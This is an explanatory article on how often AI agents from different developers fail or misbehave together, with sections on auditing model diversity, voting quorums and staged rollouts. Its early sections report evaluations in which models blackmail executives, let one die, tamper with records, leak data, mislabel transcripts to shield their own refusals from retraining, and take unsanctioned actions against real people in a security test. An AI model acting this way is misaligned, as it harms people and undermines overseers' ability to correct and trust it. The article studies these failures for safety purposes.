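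Each scenario has two prompts, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only presents it as desirable. Twelve models ran each prompt once, which gave up to 80 usable runs per model. Other models scored each run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counted as intentional misconduct. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations. The other models' violation rates ranged from 16% for Llama-4-Maverick to 63% for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 44%.

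Li and colleagues also had each model judge its own runs. The models flagged 247 of their 298 violations (83%) as misconduct, with rates from 61% to 96% across models. This suggests that most of the violations didn't come from ignorance of the rule. It doesn't prove that the models recognised the violations while committing them, because as judges they had a scoring guide that described such misconduct and no target to meet.

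A model may therefore be able to catch misconduct that it would commit itself. The invoice company could have a second agent check for invented purchase orders, even if that agent would invent them too when given the same target. Using another developer's model for the check may help a little, because GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reported a violation rate for their own runs that was 2.5 to 5 percentage points lower than the other judges did.

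### The blackmail experiment of 2025

The best-known comparison of misconduct across developers is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiment from June 2025, the original version of the blackmail test. Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, in simulated companies. In the blackmail scenario, the agent learns from company emails that an executive is having an affair, and it can threaten to reveal this. According to Nolan's Fortune news report *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

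In a more extreme scenario, the agent could cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die. Most of the models would do so if the company planned to replace them and the executive's agenda conflicted with their goal. Anthropic's researchers concluded that this consistency pointed to a fundamental risk in language-model agents rather than "a quirk of any particular company's approach".

The scenarios were contrived, as the researchers largely acknowledged. They deliberately made the models choose between failing and doing harm, whereas an agent in a real company could usually raise an objection or find another way. The rates therefore don't predict how often agents will blackmail anyone. The restricted choice also weakens the comparison between developers, because models that would have chosen different alternatives can look alike when they have none.

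Two OpenAI models in the same experiment attempted blackmail much less often, o3 in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. But Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) warn in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that these two models faced a modified scenario, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the others.

If an operator had split a fleet equally among the five models with high rates, about 86% of its agents would have attempted blackmail in that scenario, which is hardly better than running the whole fleet on one of them. The follow-up with 22 models showed that the models had diverged widely by May 2026. A mixed fleet would now do better than a fleet on one of the worst models, but only because some of its models are safer, and a fleet using only the safer models would do better still.

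Low rates in a famous test may also understate how often models would misbehave elsewhere. In a separate experiment, Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, and its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

### When two developers tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic's tests compared four OpenAI models with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 tended to flatter users or agree with them too readily, and every model sometimes contacted outsiders about apparent wrongdoing without permission.

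On other tests, a model's developer did not predict its behaviour well. Bowman and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, whereas o3 was about as cautious as Claude Sonnet 4. In the other half of the exercise, OpenAI (2025) tested for scheming and found the lowest rates in one model from each developer, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, while o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did worse. Each model also did especially well or badly on particular groups of scheming tests, which is consistent with the models failing in partly different situations.

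The two developers' models sometimes failed in opposite ways. When OpenAI tested them on factual questions without tools such as web browsing, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made up more facts. If the invoice company's agents behaved the same way, half the fleet would send too many cases to the clerks and the other half would pay invoices based on made-up details.

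Comparing the rates is risky because each developer built its tests around its own models. One of OpenAI's tests used conversations that people had found by trying to make particular OpenAI models break their instructions. OpenAI replayed these conversations to the Claude models, which resisted better than most of OpenAI's, as OpenAI had expected. Choosing conversations this way biases the comparison, but the result also suggests that some triggers are specific to the model they were found on. Bowman and colleagues recommend treating Anthropic's blackmail test and its companion scenarios as proof that models are capable of such behaviour, not as measurements of how misaligned each model is.

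### Models from six developers in 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In one scenario, a research agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment and been overruled. In another, a founder who is closing his company asks an agent to help hide a $35,000 payment to himself. In a third, an agent discovers that its company may have overstated a safety result, and leaders tell it to drop the matter. The table shows how many of 20 runs ended in each kind of misconduct for seven of the models.

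| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Tampered with company records | Sent confidential information outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 (11 secretly) | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 (1 secretly) | 17 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

A different model does worst in each scenario. If a fleet ran only on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 95% of its agents would interfere in the first scenario, and if it ran only on Grok 4.3, 95% would tamper with records in the second. In a fleet split evenly between the two models, 55% would interfere in the first and about 63% would tamper in the second. Splitting the fleet would replace near-total failure in one scenario with partial failure in both, which is an improvement if harm grows more than proportionally with the share of agents that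 misbehave.

Models from the same developer also differed. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in more than half of its runs, but Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Even a single model could fail in opposite directions. In some runs GPT-5.5 altered the founder's records for him, and in another it used his laptop to warn the investors after he told it to stop.

Twenty runs are too few to rank the models. A model with no violations in 20 runs could still have a true rate of about 16%. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenarios by trying them on certain models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro for the experiment scenario and Claude Opus 4.5 for both the experiment and fraud scenarios. A low rate for another model may only mean that nobody searched for a version of the scenario that would make it misbehave. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also raised the possibility that it was in a test in 12 of its 20 runs of the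 first scenario, more often than any other model's.

The clearest difference between developers appeared when models judged other models. Lynch and colleagues collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on moral grounds, for example because the work would support mass surveillance. They asked judge models whether it had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was "non-compliant". They also told the judges that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to refuse in this way.

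Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of their judgements, compared with 1% to 14% for models from four other developers. When the prompt attached the same consequence to the label "compliant" instead, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%, so its errors came mostly from the label's expected consequence rather than from misunderstanding the transcript. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the Claude models' error rates to between 7% and 23%, mainly because several then declined to give a label.

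Lynch and colleagues' results are a stronger argument for using a checker from another developer than the slight leniency in Li and colleagues' results. If one Claude model reviews another, both may be inclined to hide a violation for the same reason. But Lynch and colleagues chose topics on which Claude models tend to have strong views. Other developers' models may have their own blind spots, which these 18 transcripts don't reveal.

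### One test environment, two developers' models

Models from two developers also went beyond their instructions in the same real test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well seven models could solve a security challenge on a simulated network. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. On 28 July 2026, staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped the evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

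Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. The number of actions exaggerates the difference, because one agent can take many actions in the course of one plan. Counting runs is fairer:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
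| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume the runs were independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind. AISI traces most of the actions to a single sustained line of activity by Mythos 5. The nine runs therefore provide less evidence than nine independent failures would.

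The result for the five other models is also weak evidence that they behave well. If the 44 runs were split equally among them, each model had about nine. A model as prone to unsanctioned actions as Mythos 5 would have about a 12% chance of taking none in nine runs.

These runs show that both developers' models can go outside the permitted scope on this kind of task, and suggest that Mythos 5 does so more often. They can't show whether the two models tend to do so in the same situations, because all the runs involved essentially one situation. AISI can't yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that they were acting on real people.

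The test environment was a shared cause. In several runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. The prompt didn't forbid deceiving people or using the internet for purposes unrelated to the task, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. Impossible tasks had also preceded the attack on Hugging Face earlier that month. The mistake in the prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, though, because some agents acted this way even with the instructions they needed.

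One organisation's settings can thus put models from several developers under the same pressure to break the rules. If the invoice company sets a target that its agents can't reach within the rules, it has to correct the target, just as it would have to rewrite an unclear payment policy.

### Similar rates don't show joint failure

Suppose the company tests two models in 100 scenarios, and each misbehaves in 30 of them. The two sets of 30 scenarios could be identical, completely separate or anything in between. The four possible outcomes form a two-by-two table, written here as one column for each of three cases:

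| What the models do | No overlap | Independent | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both misbehave | 0% | 9% | 30% |
| Only the first misbehaves | 30% | 21% | 0% |
| Only the second misbehaves | 30% | 21% | 0% |
| Neither misbehaves | 40% | 49% | 70% |
| Correlation ρ | −0.43 | 0 | 1 |

In a fleet split evenly between these models, the share of scenarios in which every agent misbehaves could be anywhere from 0% to 30%, even though both models have the same average misbehavior rate in every case.

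The safest amount of overlap depends on which failures a company most needs to prevent. If two models each misbehave in 30% of scenarios, at least one misbehaves in 60% of scenarios when there is no overlap, 51% when the models are independent and 30% when they overlap completely. Complete overlap is therefore safest if a single agent can do most of the damage, for example by leaking a customer database. But if the company needs half its fleet to keep working, or wants one model to catch the other's misbehavior, it is safest with no overlap.

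Different misbehavior rates don't show that two models fail independently either. If one model misbehaves in 60% of scenarios and another in 20%, the first may still misbehave in every scenario where the second does.

### What Li and colleagues' counts imply

In Li and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B each misbehaved in 43.8% of runs. If the two models had misbehaved at the same rate in each scenario, their overall rates would have stayed equal in any selection of scenarios. When Li and colleagues drew random selections from the 40 scenarios, the difference between the two rates had a 95% interval of −16 to +16 percentage points. That interval corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between the two models' per-scenario violation rates.

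Qwen3.6-27B misbehaved in 43.8% of runs and the larger Qwen3.6-Max-Preview in 28.8%, but their violations overlapped strongly. The smaller model misbehaved in 22 of the 23 runs in which the larger one did. About 10 joint violations would be expected if their violations were independent. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models both misbehaved in 19 of 80 runs, compared with about eight expected under independence.

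The published totals for each scenario also allow a rough estimate for all the models. When two different models faced the same scenario, both misbehaved about 15% of the time, compared with the roughly 10% expected if their violations were independent. Of the 66 pairs, 62 combine models from different developers. The average correlation (ρ) is about 0.3, excluding Claude Opus 4.7, whose correlation with other models is undefined because it never misbehaved.

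| What is compared | Average ρ | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|
| One model with the two different prompts | 0.57 | 1.3 |
| Two models from one family (Qwen or gpt-oss) with the same prompt | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| Two different models, nearly always from different developers | about 0.3 | 1.5 |

Changing developers therefore seems to reduce the overlap in violations more than changing the prompt or choosing a sibling model. On Chen's mathematics and science tests, by contrast, the developer made little difference to how similar two models' errors were. One possible reason is that developers train on similar text, which gives their models similar knowledge, but make different decisions about what a model should refuse to do. The comparison is rough because it rests on only two pairs of sibling models, and the estimate for different models includes cases where their prompts also differed,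 which may lower it.

Much of the remaining overlap arises because some scenarios lead nearly every model to misbehave. In four scenarios, no model misbehaved. In two others, the eleven models apart from Claude Opus 4.7 misbehaved in 20 of 22 runs. Small differences in the situation could affect many models at once. In two very similar scenarios, agents checked experimental data against statistical thresholds. They manipulated the data in 67% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but misbehaved in only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. A scenario's tendency to produce misbehavior thus plays the same role as an input's difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's theory of separately written programs.

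The judging may exaggerate the overlap. Nearly the same panel of models scored every run, and no human verified the scores. In 96.5% of runs, at least three of the four judges agreed on whether there was a violation, but if they all mistook acceptable behavior in a scenario for a violation, every model would appear to misbehave there. The scenarios are also synthetic, and each model ran each prompt only once, at temperature zero.

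The twelve models never all failed in the same scenario, because Claude Opus 4.7 behaved well in every one. But with only 40 scenarios, its true failure rate could be as high as about 9%. A good record for one version of a model may also not carry over to the next. On the same scenarios, the violation rate rose from 6% for GPT-5.1 to 21% for GPT-5.5, and from 40% for Grok 4.1 to 63% for Grok 4.20.

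To measure how often models misbehave together, researchers would have to run each model repeatedly on several hundred scenarios and publish the outcome of every run. Forty scenarios are too few to measure this for even one pair of models. Suppose two models each misbehave in 30% of scenarios. The expected number of joint failures in 40 scenarios is about four if the models fail independently and about six if their failures have a correlation of 0.3, a difference that could easily be chance. In 400 scenarios, the expected numbers are 36 and 61, which researchers could tell apart. Repeated runs would show whether a model misbehaves in a scenario consistently or only occasionally. Li and colleagues have released their agents' transcripts and the judges' scores, so anyone can already replace these estimates with exact counts for their 40 scenarios.

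## How can an operator find models that fail differently?

An operator can find models that fail differently by running each candidate on cases from the operator's own work and counting how often the models fail on the same ones. Coming from different developers is weak evidence that two models will fail differently. On Chen's tests, models from different developers made errors almost as similar as models from the same one, though in Li and colleagues' misconduct scenarios their failures seemed to overlap less. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites a comparison by Tihanyi and colleagues in which nine models from several developers wrote about 331,000 C programs. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same mistakes.

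### List what the agents share

An audit can start by listing everything two agents have in common. Ghanem, a security researcher, divides these shared components into six kinds. Ghanem's analysis concerns models that write, defend and test software, but it also applies to the invoice company if one agent approves payments and another checks them.

| What two agents may share | How it could make both fail | How to test for it |
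|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both have the same false idea of a normal invoice | Ask developers which data they used |
| Model lineage, such as the same base weights | A forged invoice that fools one also fools the other | Count joint failures on test cases |
| Training procedure and developer | The checker favours answers like its own | Hide which model wrote each answer |
| Tools and context | A planted instruction in a document misleads both | Plant a harmless instruction and see which agents follow it |
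| Method of checking | Both rely on a language model's judgement | Find out which errors an ordinary program can catch |
| Standard that the check applies | The payment policy itself is wrong | Ask the policy's owner to review it |

Switching to another developer changes the training procedure and usually the lineage, but much of the training data probably stays the same. Replacing the checker with an ordinary program can make a larger difference. A program that adds up the lines of an invoice doesn't share a language model's tendencies in interpreting text, though it can't detect a false supplier.

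Ghanem's article is conceptual and reports no new experiment. Ghanem hypothesizes that developers' names are poor predictors of which models fail together, and says this would be false if the names accounted for most of the differences in joint failure between pairs of models.

### Run every candidate on the same cases

The company next needs past invoices that clerks have checked, including unusual layouts and known frauds. General exams are a poor substitute, because models may share more errors in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Kim and colleagues' figures for general exams were 42% and 60%, although the tests differ too much to compare exactly. On the Colombian questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for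 the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

The company should test each candidate with the prompt, tools and memory it would have in service. It should run each case more than once, since the model's answers may vary, and record every outcome. Average error rates aren't enough to show whether models fail differently, as the following example shows. Three models examine the same ten fraudulent invoices, and a cross marks each one that a model wrongly approves.

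| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✗ | ✗ | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 2 |
| B | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 3 |
| C | · | · | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | · | · | · | · | 4 |

A and B are the two most accurate models, but B approves every fraudulent invoice that A approves. If the company pays an invoice only when both models approve it, it pays two fraudulent invoices with A and B, the same number as with A alone. It pays none with A and C, although C is the least accurate of the three.

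| Pair | Frauds that both approve | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0.6 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.8 |
| B and C | 1 | 1.2 |

The best choice also depends on how the company will use the models. Suppose the ten cases are invoice layouts, each of which reaches the whole fleet at once, and the company splits its fleet between two models that don't check each other. With A and B, the whole fleet fails on two layouts and half of it fails on a third. With A and C, half the fleet fails on six layouts, but never the whole fleet. If the harm from each layout is the square of the share of the fleet that fails, total harm is 2.25 for A and B, 1.5 for A and C, and 2 for A alone, so A and C is the best choice. If harm is proportional to that share, the totals are 2.5, 3 and 2, so A alone is best.

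*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proves that choosing the most accurate models for a vote is best if they err independently, so that rule fails only because errors are correlated. *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026), on models that label passages of text, describes a simple alternative, the complementary rate, which Brill and Wu proposed in 1998. It measures how often a second model is right where the first is wrong. With model A as the first model, the rate is 100% for C and zero for B.

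General measures of diversity are less useful for this choice. According to the same paper, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compared several such measures and found that they were only weakly linked to the accuracy of real groups of models. The company would do better to apply its planned payment rule to the recorded answers and count the wrong payments.

Ten invoices are far too few for a real decision. If A's two errors and C's four fell at random, they would have no invoice in common one time in three. Comparing many pairs adds another risk, because the pair with the fewest joint failures may have come out best by chance. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, so the company should set some invoices aside and test its chosen pair on them afterwards.

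### Correct for chance and repeat

The simplest way to correct for chance is to divide the observed number of joint failures by the number expected if the models failed independently. Ghanem calls the result the coincident-failure ratio. For A and B, it is 3.3. When one model checks another's work, the ratio equals the checker's miss rate on the other model's errors divided by its miss rate on errors from other sources. If the checker misses 30% of the payment agent's errors but 10% of errors that clerks planted, the ratio is 3.

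Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each kind of error. A checker might be good at catching the payment agent's arithmetic mistakes but still accept the same forged bank details that the agent does.

Tieman and Markou, of the Australian National University, use a stricter correction in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, which allows for wrong answers that attract many models. They leave out the cases that both models get right, and measure how often the two give the same wrong answer on the rest. If the models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected rate is

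h × p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

where h is how often two wrong answers from the other models match. Suppose both models are wrong on 20% of cases and h is 50%. At least one is wrong on 36% of cases and both on 4%, so the expected rate is half of 4/36, or 5.6%. If they actually give the same wrong answer 20% of the time, the excess shared error is (0.20 − 0.056)/(1 − 0.056), or about 0.15, where 1 is the maximum.

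An audit applies only to the versions tested. Ghanem would repeat it whenever either model changes, keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly, since an attacker who knew them could look for errors they don't cover. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) suggests that results expire after about 30 days, or immediately if a model, tool or document collection changes.

### Votes behind one wrong answer

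He and Yu study agents that vote on changes to computer systems, such as giving an account more permissions. They argue that an operator should measure how many votes a single wrong answer can get. Agents that make the same error can approve a harmful change, while scattered errors may only delay a decision. Correlations between pairs don't determine this number, for the same reason that they don't determine Chen's all-fail rate.

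To apply the method, the invoice company could have seven models vote on changes to suppliers' bank details. It would show them many changes that they should reject and count the approvals for each. It would then choose a small probability, such as 5%, and use the counts to estimate e, the number of wrongful approvals that the group exceeds with only that probability. It would also estimate u, the number of models that may fail to approve a valid change because they err, abstain or take too long. Finally, it would decide on f, the number of models that an attacker might control.

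With N models, the number of approvals required, q, must satisfy three conditions:

- q > f + e, so that wrongful approvals can't pass a bad change
- q > (N + f)/2, so that two conflicting changes can't both pass
- q ≤ N − f − u, so that a valid change can still pass

He and Yu illustrate the conditions with invented numbers for seven models, of which an attacker might control one.

| | Seven copies of one model | Models from three families |
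|---|---|---|
| Wrongful approvals to allow for (e) | 5 | 2 |
| Models that may fail to approve a valid change (u) | 2 | 1 |
| Approvals needed for safety | 7 | 5 |
| Approvals available for a valid change | 4 | 5 |

With seven copies, any rule strict enough to be safe would also block valid changes. The mixed group works if the company requires exactly five approvals. He and Yu haven't tested whether real mixed groups reach these numbers. They caution that a different developer, prompt or tool helps only if it measurably lowers e or u.

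A few hundred examples can't support a claim about one-in-a-million failures. If a group approves none of 300 bad changes, its true rate of wrongful approval could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million cases without a failure. An audit can therefore find models that share everyday errors, but it can hardly measure the rare days when whole models fail together.

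### Estimating similarity from ordinary answers

Clerks must check every test invoice by hand, so an operator might want to shorten its list of candidates first. Tieman and Markou estimate how alike the processes behind two models' answers are, without needing to know which answers are right. They use file compression, which saves space by exploiting patterns. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. With C for compressed size, the distance between texts x and y is

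[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))]/max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose one answer compresses to 400 bytes, another to 500, and the two together to 700. The distance is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. If the answers had no patterns in common, they would compress to 900 bytes together and the distance would be 1.

The researchers gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per model to each request, about 190,000 in all. They measured the distance between the models in each of the 703 pairs. Because this distance also depends on which characters the models use, they shuffled the bytes of every answer 20 times and measured the distances again. They subtracted the part of the original distance that they could predict from the shuffled texts. The remainder reflects differences in how the models arrange their text.

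This correction changed the conclusions. On the original measure, GPT-5.6 and Grok (0.678) were almost exactly as far apart as Granite and Hermes (0.675). After the correction, GPT-5.6 and Grok were slightly more different than their characters predicted, and Granite and Hermes were clearly less different. Across all pairs, models farther apart on the original measure tended to share slightly more errors, while models farther apart on the corrected measure tended to share fewer.

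Tieman and Markou then tested whether the corrected distance predicted shared errors on ten unrelated benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, science and logic. After they adjusted for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning, the average correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Average excess shared error fell from 0.167 among the closest pairs to 0.086 among the most distant, which still shared more errors than chance predicts. Similarity in meaning alone did not predict shared errors, as excess shared error was about 0.14 at both ends of that scale.

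A correlation of −0.216 is too weak to use for choosing a particular pair, since it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the pairs' ranking that remains after the adjustments. The result also depends on how the researchers adjust for accuracy. When they adjusted only for accuracy, the correlation was −0.143 using ranks but −0.026 assuming a straight-line relationship. They argue that ranks fit the data better.

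All the benchmarks were question-answering tests, and the models had no agent tools. Memory, tools and contact with other agents could make models more or less alike. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether a group of models chosen for their distance from each other performs better. For now, an operator could use the method to decide which candidates to test first, but would still need its own checked cases.

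### Training models to fail differently

If no suitable pair exists, a developer might try to train one. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether several accurate models can learn from one dataset without all failing on the same cases. Their mathematical theory covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to pay an invoice. The answer depends on whether errors come from random choices during training or from the data.

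Random choices, such as the order in which a model sees its examples, can differ between models trained on the same data. Suppose one training run gets a particular case wrong with probability q, which must be below one half. Let s be the probability that two runs with the same random choices but different datasets disagree about that case. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a developer trains k models on one dataset with new random choices each time, the probability that all of them get the case wrong is at most

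(2q + √s)ᵏ

This bound holds for at least a share 1 − √s of the datasets the developer might have drawn. If q is 5% and s is 1%, the probability that three models all fail is at most 0.8% for at least 90% of datasets. On the remaining datasets, they might fail together much more often.

Stable training helps models differ. If a different dataset hardly changes the result, most of the errors must come from the random choices, which are different for each model.

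New random choices don't help when the data lacks the necessary examples. Suppose 1 in 1,000 invoices is of a certain valid kind. A dataset of 1,000 invoices has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind, and every model trained on it may then reject them. The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 invoices and to about 1% with 4,600. More generally, Cohen and colleagues prove that reducing the probability of joint failure to γ can require a dataset larger by a factor that grows with log(1/γ), however many models the developer trains.

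A simpler method is to train each model on separate data. The models' errors on a given case are then independent, so three models that each get it wrong 5% of the time will all get it wrong together 0.0125% of the time. This takes three times as much data, but Cohen and colleagues consider it more practical than making training stable, which usually takes even more.

Most operators can't use this method fully because they adapt a model that a developer has already trained. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of a blind spot that makes every adapted version fail on a certain kind of invoice, and the versions never fail on it otherwise. Three versions of one base model then have a 10% chance of all failing, compared with 0.1% for versions of three independent base models. Even if the invoice company adapted one model to three separate sets of invoices, all three versions could still have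 the blind spot.

### A faulty specification

No mixture of models can make up for a wrong rule that they all follow. Ghanem points out that a group of any size still judges work against a specification it didn't write. Suppose a company's policy requires agents to pay any invoice that matches a purchase order, but doesn't require them to check whether the order has already been paid. If a supplier bills the same order twice under different invoice numbers, every agent that follows the policy will approve both invoices. An audit based on the same policy would count those approvals as correct.

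Ghanem cites the shared failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment, but they are weak evidence because most of the faulty programs violated a clear specification.

To find such faults, Ghanem proposes both a review by the person responsible for the requirement and test cases based on what the system is meant to achieve. The company could include a duplicate bill among its test invoices and label it "do not pay", regardless of the policy. If all the models approve the bill, the company should correct the policy before looking for another model.

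## How does a staged rollout limit a shared failure?

A staged rollout limits a shared failure by giving an update to a small part of the fleet first, so that the operator can stop a faulty update before it reaches the rest. While the update spreads, some agents still run the old version, and a fault introduced by the update can't affect them directly. This makes the fleet temporarily diverse without requiring a second developer or a weaker model.

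A staged rollout also lowers the average number of failures, unlike a permanent split between equally reliable models, because the invoice company can use what it learns from its first 10 agents to protect the other 990. It is therefore useful even when harm is proportional to the number of failures. The protection ends when the last agent has the update, and it doesn't cover faults that the old version already had.

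### Comparing a canary group with a control group

The first group to receive an update is called the canary group. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google automated the comparison between this group and the rest. One tool installs a change on part of a service. A second system compares that part with a control group on the old version, using checks such as whether the canary group crashes significantly more often. If any check fails, the first tool can reverse the change, pause it or alert a person. The second system needs at least five minutes of data and evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day.

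The invoice company could introduce a new model version in much the same way:

1. Choose 10 agents at random as the canary group and another 10 as the control group, and give both the same mix of invoices.
2. Choose a few measures, such as the share of invoices approved, the share passed to clerks and the errors that clerks find in a random sample.
3. Set a waiting period and decide how large a difference would count as a failure.
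4. If the canary group does no worse, expand to 100 agents, then 500, then all 1,000, and repeat the comparison each time. If the result is unclear, hold the update where it is. If the canary group does worse, roll back.

The control group matters because invoices change from day to day. If harder ones arrive at the end of the month, errors rise on any version, and someone comparing the same agents before and after the update would wrongly blame the update. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls before-and-after comparisons risky. It also recommends using no more than about a dozen measures, because poorly chosen ones cause false alarms and people then start to ignore the system.

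This has happened at Google, where some users ignored a failed check and released a broken version. If a user keeps retrying a rejected change, the system may also eventually accept the fault as normal, because it learns what is normal from past changes.

Davidovič and Beyer estimate that the system has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. They also report noticeably more incidents in groups that don't use it, but those groups may differ in other ways. The developers found the system's effect very hard to measure, because nobody knows how bad a prevented outage would have been.

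### How much harm a small first group prevents

The harm an update does before rollback is roughly

share of the fleet updated × failure rate × time to detection

multiplied by the amount of work the whole fleet does per unit of time. Suppose a new version makes the company's agents pay 5% of invoices wrongly, and the company finds and reverses the fault after six hours. At 200 invoices per agent per day, the whole fleet handles 50,000 invoices in that time and pays 2,500 wrongly. If only 1% of the fleet has the update, its 10 agents handle 500 invoices and pay 25 wrongly.

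A fault in a small group is easy to overlook in the overall error rate. In Google's example, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall rate rises by one percentage point. The operator therefore has to count errors separately for each version.

Like Google's, the calculation assumes that detection takes equally long in both cases. That is reasonable for an obvious fault, but a rare one takes longer to show up in a small group. Suppose the new version pays 1 invoice in 1,000 wrongly, and the company becomes suspicious after five such payments. The company then needs another six hours to investigate and roll back.

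| | 1% of the fleet updated | Whole fleet updated |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices handled per day | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Average time until five wrong payments | 2.5 days | 36 minutes |
| Wrong payments in the next six hours | 0.5 | 50 |
| Total wrong payments | 5.5 | 55 |

The small group reduces the harm tenfold here rather than a hundredfold, because the company needs five wrong payments to notice the fault with or without staging. Staging reduces harm the most when the delay doesn't depend on the number of errors, for example when a supplier takes two weeks to complain or engineers need a day to find the cause.

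### Slow faults and simultaneous updates

Some faults appear long after an update, when other updates may have reached the same machines. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, has more than 300 updates a day. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that decides which of them to stop. An update first passes through three environments, called stage, canary and pilot. It then goes to a lightly used region, a busier one, and finally the remaining regions, half at a time.

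When a fault occurs, Gandalf counts it as evidence against the updates that the same machine received beforehand, giving more weight to recent ones. Faults that were already occurring before an update count in that update's favour. One part of the system analyses the hour before and after each update and produces a decision within about five minutes. Another analyses up to 30 days of data and takes about three hours. The second part is needed to detect faults that take longer to appear. For example, after one update to Azure's network software, machines in the canary environment crashed 24 to 72 hours later because the update did not account for one version of the hardware.

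The wait between steps therefore has to be longer than faults take to appear. If the invoice company updates 10, 100, 500 and then 1,000 agents at six-hour intervals, the whole fleet has the new version after 18 hours. A fault that appears 30 hours after an update would affect every agent. With two days between steps, it would appear while only the first 10 agents had the update, but a sound update would take six days to reach the whole fleet.

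When an update fixes a dangerous flaw, a slow rollout leaves machines exposed for longer. In early 2018, Azure had to protect millions of machines quickly against Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws in processors. Its engineers set Gandalf, the system that monitors Azure's rollouts, to miss as few faults as possible. They accepted more false alarms because they had enough staff to investigate them.

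Between January and November 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures early in updates to the software that hosts customers' virtual machines. Its decisions to stop these updates were correct 92.4% of the time, and Microsoft traced no serious outage to an update that Gandalf had let through. The system blocked 99.2% of the updates it flagged as suspicious before they reached the production regions. These are Microsoft's own figures, and they don't include a comparison with similar updates released without Gandalf.

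For the services that create and manage virtual machines, Gandalf caught about 95% of faulty updates. The paper says it raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults, so it caught 37 of 39. The paper also reports that Gandalf detected 99.8% of faulty updates, but that figure seems to be the share of approved updates that were sound.

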